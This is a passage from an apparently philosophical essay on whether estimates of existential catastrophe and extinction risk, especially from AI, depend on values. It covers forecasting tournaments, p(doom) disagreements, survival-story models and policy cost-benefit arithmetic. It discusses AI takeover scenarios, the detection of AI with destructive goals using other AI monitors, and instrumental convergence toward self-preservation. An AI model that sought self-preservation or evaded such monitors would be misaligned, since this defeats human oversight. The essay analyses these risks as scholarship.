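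On the fourth definition, whether the farmers' future counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the value an assessor gives it. An assessor who adds up happiness over all lives, and hopes that people will settle the galaxy, might give it 1 out of 100. Another, who thinks a future is good if people live long and freely on fair terms, might give it 60. The loss is 99 by the first estimate and 40 by the second, so only the first assessor calls it an existential catastrophe. For an assessor who gives it 30, the loss is 70, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent but not if α is 90 per cent. The answer also depends on beliefs about facts. Someone who shares the first assessor's values but expects industrial civilisation to destroy itself within 200 years may think that the farmers' future is better than the one we were going to have.

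Suppose two forecasters agree on the probability of everything that might happen this century. They give 3 per cent to the death of everyone with no successors, 2 per cent to the thriving machines, 4 per cent to the farmers, 5 per cent to the powerless humans, and 86 per cent to something better. Both therefore put human extinction at 3 + 2 = 5 per cent, and the end of all Earth-originating intelligent life at 3 per cent. The first forecaster welcomes the machines but considers the farmers' society a catastrophe, so her probability of existential catastrophe is 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 per cent. The second would be content with the farmers' society but thinks nothing can make up for the end of the human species, and arrives at 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 per cent.

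The two forecasters' values determine which outcomes they add up, so they could agree on the probability of every outcome and still publish different totals. Their values did not influence how much evidence they demanded or which method they used, as values did in the arguments about inductive risk. The probability of existential catastrophe therefore depends on values because what counts as an existential catastrophe depends on them, whereas the question is harder to answer for extinction.

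### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that a definition in terms of lost value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value system". They mean the group that holds what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three views. Total utilitarianism says that we should make total well-being as large as possible, including by adding happy people. Transhumanism sees value in ways of living that go beyond present human biology. Strong longtermism says that in some situations we may have to choose the option with the best expected effects in the very long run.

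Cremer and Kemp give some evidence that these views are uncommon. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, a broader category that includes utilitarians, and 90 per cent of those who answered a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association were men. They accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they object to a small group defining disaster for a species that mostly disagrees with it, and they would give the public a say.

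Cremer and Kemp also object to Ord's proposal that humanity make itself safe first and work out what its potential is afterwards, in a period he calls the Long Reflection. They reply that we cannot tell whether our potential is safe before we know what it is. They grant that Ord's order makes sense for an asteroid, which would rule out nearly every future that anyone wants. It works less well for a proposal to slow down technology, which a transhumanist may regard as a threat to our potential and somebody else as a way of protecting it.

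Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four parts. Two would be ethical: whether extinction is good or bad, and which forms of society are good or bad. The other two would cover what contributes to global catastrophes and what contributes to human extinction, which scientists could study without first settling the ethical questions. Even so, they write, "Risk analysis will always be at least partly subjective and value-laden," though precise definitions and openly stated assumptions can make it more objective.

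Showing that an estimate is subjective takes different evidence from showing that it is value-laden. Cremer and Kemp point out that any description of how a disaster would kill everyone involves some speculation, and that researchers' imaginations differ. This makes an estimate subjective in the sense that it is somebody's credence. It makes the estimate value-laden only if researchers' preferences also guide what they imagine, which Cremer and Kemp think likely. Their remedy removes values from the description of the event but does not remove the speculation about how it would happen.

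Defenders of the broader definitions can reply that one can define a catastrophe in terms of value without specifying whose values count. An insurance policy covering "the loss of your most valuable possession" can have the same wording for everyone, though a violinist and a farmer will claim for different things. Cremer and Kemp concede that Ord's definition and the one based on expected value are neutral in this way, at least in theory. But they say that the people who use these definitions in practice fill them in with techno-utopian values, and that the neutral wording makes this harder to notice. They find Bostrom's definition more transparent because anyone can see what he wants and reject it.

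The reply works for defining existential catastrophe, but not for estimating its probability. Nobody can work out the probability of losing most of the future's value without deciding, at least roughly, which futures have lost it. Ord's estimate can therefore only be the probability of the outcomes that Ord counts as existential catastrophes.

A better defence of the broader concept is that studying only extinction leaves out a permanent tyranny in which almost everybody suffers, which most people would probably think at least as bad. Greaves adds that even people who don't regard extinction as a great evil are likely to want a term for catastrophes on this scale.

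However, researchers can study the tyranny without defining the event in evaluative terms. They can estimate the probability that one government will control the whole world for at least 1,000 years, and leave readers to judge how bad that would be. Greaves suggests something like this for scientific work, where researchers would use the broad concept to pick out which possibilities deserve separate, less value-laden study. Cremer and Kemp similarly propose starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Someone's values still determine which events go on the list, but even Rudner did not base his argument on the choice of what to study. Leaving out a disaster that other people care about does not change the probabilities of the events on the list.

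### One in six

Ord's best-known figure is a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, but people often report it as the chance of extinction. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) refers to extinction in its headline, then correctly gives the figure for "existential catastrophe". Chivers writes that Ord sees about a one in six chance that we won't survive. An AI-generated summary of Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (2020), also treats the figure as the chance of extinction, and Cremer and Kemp cite an example of this mistake from The New Yorker. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) has the right term in its headline. Ord's own phrasing has not always helped. In the University of Oxford's *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE*, he said 1 in 6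 was the chance "we don't get through the next hundred years".

The probability of existential catastrophe can be much higher than the probability of extinction. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10. If that were all extinction, it would mean 800 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. But an AI might take over without killing everyone. A commenter on the EA Forum, a website about how to do the most good, guessed that there was a 1 in 3 chance of extinction if AI took over. If a third of Ord's figure were extinction, the probability of extinction would be 1 in 30, and the expected deaths from it would be about 270 million. Ord may well think the share is higher, but readers can't work it out from the 1 in 10 figure alone.

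The confusion also makes forecasters' estimates hard to compare. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the probability that AI will kill all humans above 10 per cent. Leaving aside the periods that the two figures cover, this is more pessimistic than Ord's 1 in 10, because Ord's figure also includes existential catastrophes that some people survive.

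A refuge that kept a few thousand people alive through a nuclear winter might do a great deal to prevent extinction but almost nothing to prevent a permanent dictatorship, so a government official who reads 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction will overestimate what the refuge can achieve. And a reader who would be happy with the society of farmers may be alarmed by a number that includes the chance of futures like theirs.

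### Whether plain extinction is value-free

Defining extinction can also involve value judgements, even though it seems to avoid the problems of defining existential catastrophe by requiring only a count of survivors.

The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) asked whether it is better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. In *Announcing*, the post that introduced the debate, the organiser defined "our" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, on the moral ground that most of the value in the future probably lies in worlds where digital minds matter and are flourishing. Under this definition, it would not be extinction if conscious AI systems killed every human being and went on to live good lives.

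Some participants found this hard to accept, and one wrote in the *Discussion Thread* that the definition departed so far from common sense that they had ignored it when voting. The organiser then considered a refinement, under which a takeover by AI systems that were not conscious or morally valuable would count as extinction after all. Another participant objected that this put judgements about moral value into the question, so people who think there are no moral facts might disagree indefinitely about whether an extinction had happened. They also asked how to classify a case in which some small part of the AI system had a little moral value.

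Whether AI poses an extinction risk depends on what extinction means. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that even if AI killed all of us, human-originating civilisation would continue, because the AI would carry it on. If extinction means the end of that civilisation, AI is hardly an extinction risk, and someone who cared only about preventing extinction would have no reason to work on making AI safe. On the ordinary definition, though, AI killing all of us would clearly be extinction.

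We can keep most value judgements out of the definition of extinction by naming a species and a date. "No member of *Homo sapiens* will be alive on 1 January 2100" contains no moral terms. Someone may have to decide borderline cases, such as whether people with heavily edited genes count, but a biologist from another planet who cared nothing for us or our machines could check whether the statement was true. We would still be asking about that event, rather than the end of intelligent life, because we care about human beings, but that gives nobody a reason to raise or lower the probability.

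## Do values explain why estimates of extinction by AI differ so much?

Specifying the species and the date makes clear which event people are forecasting, but their forecasts still differ. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. In a population of 8 billion, those answers imply 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths. People who dread extinction more may give higher numbers, but forecasters may also start from different evidence or answer different questions.

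### The persuasion tournament

The figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and biology, along with many short-range questions, and shared their written reasons with each other. (The organisers counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.) Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about extinction, so the organisers offered money for persuading other participants and for predicting what they would say. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to similar answers. The two groups still disagreed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants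 changed their minds, even among the most active.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that people disagreed widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25 per cent or less and a quarter gave 12 per cent or more, which is 48 times as much. The two groups' medians differ only about eightfold, so expertise in AI cannot be the main reason the estimates differ.

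### Estimates since the tournament

In its latest survey of AI risk, run in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow, and at 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Extinction is presumably less likely than such a catastrophe, but the survey doesn't show how much less.

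Individual estimates cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put a survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed the 10 per cent estimate. Since language models learn from human writing, their answers are better evidence of what people have written about the risk than of the risk itself.

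### Different evidence and starting points

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. If ignorance of AI explained low estimates of extinction, we might expect the more accurate forecasters to be more worried. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the 38 questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

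The institute also looked directly for the source of the disagreement. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best test questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. The study later appeared in a journal as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

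Narayanan and Kapoor report that the follow-up traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Consistent with this, tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biology. Someone who expects the world to change slowly and distrusts long arguments about the future will start from a low probability for almost any unprecedented disaster. That starting point need not depend on how bad they think the disaster would be.

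Expectations about the pace of AI can also make a large difference. In the 2026 survey, the median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher under rapid progress. Two people with identical values who agreed about the danger in each scenario would still give different overall estimates if only one of them thought rapid progress likely. Superforecasters on the same panel thought a smaller AI disaster more likely than the experts did, so they are not simply more relaxed about AI. They gave a 70 per cent probability to a disaster by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while the experts gave 62 per cent.

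Part of the spread comes from people being unsure of their own estimates. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Those forecasts were mostly about AI progress, and experts may well be more uncertain about extinction.

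### Different questions

The worried and sceptical groups of 2023 gave much closer estimates when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent probability, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question covered more outcomes as well as a longer period, so the answers do not show that the sceptics expected eventual extinction. But the ratio between the groups' estimates fell from more than 160 to 1.3 without anyone's values having to change.

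The format of the answer also affects estimates. In a survey of the public, the institute found that asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. In the comments on the announcement, an employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, since most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still change the estimates enormously.

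Forecasters may also assume different things about what governments will do. Some members of the 2026 panel gave low estimates partly because they expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that if we were certain to deflect any large asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be nearly zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the deflection programme. A government deciding whether to act needs to know the risk if it does nothing. For AI, it is hard to define doing nothing, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them.

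These differences make lists of individual estimates hard to use, as *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* warns. ("P(doom)" is a common name for a person's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) But in the tournament, everyone gave estimates for the same event and date, and the AI experts' estimates still differed by a factor of 48.

### Different values

About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had been to a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Concern for future generations is common in the effective altruism movement, so the experts' values may have raised their estimates. But people who go to such meetings also hear more arguments that AI is dangerous, and people who already believe it is dangerous have more reason to go.

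Field's survey of 111 AI experts has the same problem. It found two clusters of opinion, one that regards AI as a controllable tool and another that regards it as an uncontrollable agent. Experts rated, from 1 to 5, their agreement that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. The average was 3.4 among those who wanted advanced AI soon and 1.8 among those who wanted nobody ever to build it. The belief that AI can be turned off is at least as likely to make people want the technology as to result from their wanting it.

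Other answers make it possible to compare moral disagreement with factual disagreement, at least roughly.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Some AI systems, now or in future, may have a welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

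The groups disagree most about the off switch, which is a question of fact. They hardly disagree about whether safety work is a waste of time, though we might expect people who value progress differently to disagree about that. The question about welfare is partly moral, and safety researchers do answer it differently from the other groups. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so these numbers are suggestive at best.

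Field also found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Among all respondents, 63 per cent knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Better information might make the least worried experts more worried, or they may have read little about the danger because they already thought it unlikely.

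People who give a low estimate may also be expressing a lack of concern about the risk. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay by a philosopher, argues that when other philosophers dismiss the risk from AI, it is usually unclear whether they think it is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. It is also unclear which of these views was held by the experts in Field's survey who agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

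To isolate the effect of values, researchers would have to measure them separately and compare people with the same evidence and starting point. Without such a comparison, there is only indirect evidence that values change these estimates a great deal, but good evidence that worldviews and the wording of questions do.

### No reference class, theory or track record

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think the numbers are too poor to guide policy, whatever produced them. They say that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to use a reference class, as an insurer does with past accidents among similar drivers. AI has no such class, and they think that comparisons with the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution give no information about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers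 do to work out how often large asteroids strike from thousands of observations of small ones. No comparable theory covers technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers", and a forecaster who relies on it can only ask for trust on the basis of a good record.

They argue that no record could justify that trust, and give an example. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never reports less than 1 per cent. If the true probability of a disaster is 1 in a million, F reports that and G reports 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times too high. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the disaster doesn't happen, G's penalty is 0.01² = 0.0001. A single forecast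 of 50 per cent for a coin toss gets a penalty of 0.25, which is 2,500 times as large.

Luck on ordinary questions therefore hides G's fault. Suppose the two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that F had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

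The example shows that a good overall record is almost no evidence about how someone handles tiny probabilities, but G could still be caught with enough forecasts. The hundred million shrinks to roughly a hundred thousand if F and G forecast the same events, because luck then affects both of them alike. Looking only at rare events is even quicker. If G gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent disasters and none of them happens, we should begin to doubt G's figures, because that outcome had only a 5 per cent probability if they were right (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A test like this could expose a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but it couldn't show whether G was wrong about AI, since extinction may not resemble the other 300 disasters.

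Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who says 0 and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. Under this score, the best report for someone who finds risks of 1 in a million and 1 per cent equally plausible is about 0.5 per cent. But this is also that person's actual credence, so the scoring rule has not distorted the estimate. The same arithmetic raises a very low estimate when the argument for safety might be flawed.

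### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk. For instance, people who think AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal membership among those who work on AI safety. In a footnote they grant that there are also reasons for underestimating the risk, but they leave these aside because "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric". In their view, only those who want governments to restrict people's freedom must justify their estimates, because a state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

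This is a value judgement about which error is worse. An official who accepts every criticism in the essay may still not know whether the risk is 0.01 or 10 per cent. She could err by restricting AI needlessly or by failing to act on a real danger, and the essay's rule is to guard against the first error. The table uses the threshold formula from the discussion of inductive risk and assumes for simplicity that the restriction would remove the danger completely.

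| A missed disaster is worse than a needless restriction by a factor of | Restrict if the probability is above | Verdict at 3 per cent (AI experts) | Verdict at 0.38 per cent (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 per cent | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| 100 | 1 per cent | Restrict | Leave alone |
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | Restrict | Restrict |

Which group is right affects the decision only in the middle row. People who think extinction is thousands of times worse than a needless restriction would support restrictions even at the lower estimate, and people who object strongly enough to restrictions would oppose them even at the higher one.

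Other philosophers put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask them to explain how humanity will survive. This is fair as a point about evidence, since stories in which we survive can be as speculative as stories in which we don't. But a government that treats AI as dangerous until somebody proves otherwise has decided that restricting AI needlessly is a more tolerable mistake than failing to restrict it when it is dangerous. Dung, in a reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, says that neither side may treat its own view as the default. That is the best rule for forming a belief, but it does not help an official who must act before either side has proved anything.

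Refusing to estimate the risk doesn't avoid the difficulty, because leaving AI alone is also a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. A reader asked whether such policies shouldn't also be good if the risk is high. The same reader objected to their claim that restricting AI would probably increase the danger. Uncertainty "cuts both ways", the reader argued, so anyone who finds the forecasts unreliable should be unsure about that claim too.

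An official can, however, use a range instead of a single number. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem to a die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. The probability of rolling a star is somewhere between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. If the official would act on a probability of 1 in 10, she already knows enough. If she would act only above 1 in 2, she has to find out more or decide how to handle the uncertainty. Giving a range is more honest than guessing a single number, but she still has to choose a threshold for acting.

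### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues try to replace the single guess with smaller ones. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
4. We can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

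Doom happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance of working gets 0.5⁴ = 6.25 per cent. An optimist who gives each a 90 per cent chance gets 0.01 per cent, and a pessimist who gives each a 10 per cent chance gets about 66 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of nine for each failure and by a factor of 6,561 for doom. These figures can't be compared with the tournament's, because "doom" here includes a drastic fall in population and the loss of human autonomy, over a period of a few thousand years.

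*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows that the figure of 6.25 per cent is unstable even if we start with odds of 50 per cent for each story. We might use AI systems to watch other AI systems, but this would work only if the watchers had acceptable goals. If half of our possible detection methods depend on this, those methods fail whenever the third story fails, and the chance that the fourth succeeds then drops from 50 to 25 per cent. There may also be ways of surviving that nobody has thought of.

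| Assumption, with even odds throughout | Probability of doom |
|---|---|
| The four stories as given | 6.25 per cent |
| Half of detection methods need AI with acceptable goals | 9.4 per cent |
| A third need such AI, and another third need a ban | 10.4 per cent |
| One additional, unknown way to survive | 3.1 per cent |
| Four additional, unknown ways | 0.39 per cent |

The highest figure is about 27 times the lowest, a wider gap than that between the tournament's two medians. Someone with no knowledge and no values could arrive at either figure, depending on how they divided up the possibilities. Grossi concludes that we can't sensibly give a number, or even a range, without stating what we assume about the unknown stories.

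Dung is more hopeful, because researchers could check this method against the older one. This method gives an upper bound, since overlooking a way to survive makes an estimate too high. The older one adds up the ways AI might destroy us and gives a lower bound, since it may overlook some of them. If the lower bound came out above the upper one, researchers would know they had made a mistake. In their *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, where a good list leaves out little. But people know those reasons from experience, and they have no experience of a species surviving machines more capable than itself.

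People who agree on the probability could still disagree about how to use it. Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, considers the rule that governments should not choose policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. Suppose that a sufficient likelihood is 1 in 1,000, and that companies plan to release 100 AI systems, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 probability of causing a catastrophe. No single release breaks the rule, but together they carry a risk of about 1 per cent, ten times the limit. The rule does not specify whether to judge one release or the whole series, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the shorter-term view, as they have with climate change.

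Cappelen and colleagues reply that an ideal application of the rule would eventually lead to a ban. Each release makes later ones more likely, because society comes to depend on AI, and an official should take that into account when judging the first release. The risk also grows as the systems improve, until the risk from a single year's development exceeds the limit. They agree with Vredenburgh about the politics, and add that a ban in Europe alone would do little to reduce the danger while the United States and China kept developing AI.

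## How far does the priority of preventing extinction change with one's ethics?

Even if the probability of extinction is fixed, moral theories differ widely on how bad extinction would be, and so on how much to spend on preventing it.

### What extinction would destroy

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone, an example David Thorstad retells in *High risk, low reward*. With 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. If only these deaths matter, the second war is about 1 per cent worse. Parfit thought it many times worse, because it would also prevent all future human lives.

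Total utilitarians agree with Parfit, since they count each happy life that never begins as a loss. Nick Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more lives, a figure close to Kent's. If he is right, the loss from killing the last 1 per cent of people would be over a million times the loss from killing the first 99 per cent.

Other philosophers count only harm to people who exist or will exist whatever we do, so on their view nobody is deprived by never being born. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a view of this kind. She argues that extinction is wrong because of the pain and early death it brings to people alive at the time, and their distress at knowing that nobody will come after them. On such a view, killing everyone would be about as bad as 8 billion separate murders. But if everybody freely decided not to have children, humanity might die out without anyone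 being wronged.

A third group values humanity's continuation for its own sake. Extinction would end every culture and family, leave our projects unfinished, and stop all art and science. Someone can think it terrible for music to end without thinking that the world would be better with 20 billion people than with 10 billion. On this view, extinction is worse than the deaths alone, but people who hold it can disagree about how much worse.

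Finally, some people think the end of humanity would be no loss, or even a gain. Antinatalists hold that being born is always a harm. Others expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that even some people who care mainly about the far future would rather prevent suffering in it than ensure that it has people. Most people with these views would still object to killing 8 billion people who want to live.

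These differences can reverse a decision. Suppose a government can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, or lower the probability of Parfit's first war by 0.2 points at the same cost. Among people now alive, the first option saves 8 million expected lives and the second saves nearly 16 million, so anyone who counts only present people should choose the second. A total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's figure should choose the first, because they count 10 trillion expected lives from reducing the risk of extinction. Someone who values humanity's continuation should also choose the first only if they think humanity's end is at least as bad as about 8 billion further deaths.

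### What people say when asked

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison on the public. They first asked 183 Americans whether extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. In the main experiments, people ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Anyone who counts only deaths should choose the first difference, which is 6.4 billion deaths, over the second, which is 1.6 billion. People who chose the second difference found extinction "uniquely bad".

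The researchers gave different groups different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people infertile but killed nobody. In a third, they asked people to remember the long-term consequences. In the last, they described a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would enjoy unless it went extinct.

| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
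|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in a different order, as a third of the students asked the plain question did. Chance could also explain the American result for sterility.

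Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and forget the future. The reminder supports this, because it roughly doubled the share in both countries without giving anyone a new moral theory, though it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Describing a good future raised the share further, which suggests that many people's judgement depends on what they expect the future to be like. However, that version also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so it may have appealed to people who value those things for their own sake.

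The researchers recruited only 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk, through a newsletter and social media groups. Most of them found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Their values may have differed from the public's, or they may have pictured a long and happy future without being told to.

### Counting only people alive now

A government can make preventing extinction a high priority without counting future people. American agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for safety and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

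There are about 330 million Americans. Cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would therefore be worth

0.001 × 330 million × $10 million = $3.3 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation. They propose a ten-year package that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then value a life at only $7 million, assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits by 7 per cent a year. The package is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. On their best guesses, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

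The weakest number is the cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. It rests on readers imagining a great many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and agreeing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. That fraction is a credence, and no record of past successes backs it up. On the paper's cautious assumptions, the package would stop being worth its cost if the cut were smaller than about 0.06 percentage points.

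Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion for a purely selfish person. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year. He then derives a rule for the best level of spending. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, then

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

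Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. If the risk is 1 per cent, and spending 1 per cent more lowers it by a hundredth of 1 per cent of its size, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of its income. In his full model, the central assumptions give 15.8 per cent, though he also finds cases where the country should spend nothing because the risk is low and the spending does little. Even with the same values, then, the answer can range from nothing to nearly a sixth of the economy.

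These calculations contain value judgements too. They leave out foreigners, and they put a higher value on a statistical life in a rich country because people there can pay more. They also assume that what people will pay to avoid a small risk at work is a fair guide to the value of avoiding everyone's death.

Counting future people as well would justify much larger sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley describe a government that pays scientists high salaries to abandon slightly risky research, builds underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cuts pensions, medical care and parks to pay for it. They think voters would reject such a government. People who care only about themselves and people who care about the next million years could both support the $400 billion package, but only the second group has much reason to want the colonies.

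### Thorstad's model

Thorstad accepts total utilitarianism for the sake of argument but denies that it requires people to put preventing extinction above everything else. In an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad credits the basic model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the probability of extinction in each century. Assume that neither ever changes. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

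V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 per cent, the future is worth only 4v, because humanity will probably not last long. If r is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, and cannot affect later centuries. Our probability of surviving the century rises by f × r. If we survive, we get v for this century and V for everything afterwards, which add up to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The cut is therefore worth

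(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

The value of halving the risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Halving a risk of 20 per cent raises our chance of a future worth 5v by 10 percentage points, and halving a risk of 2 per cent raises our chance of a future worth 50v by 1 point. Both are worth 0.5v, or half a century of human life. But cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.05v when the risk starts at 20 per cent and 0.5v when it starts at 2 per cent.

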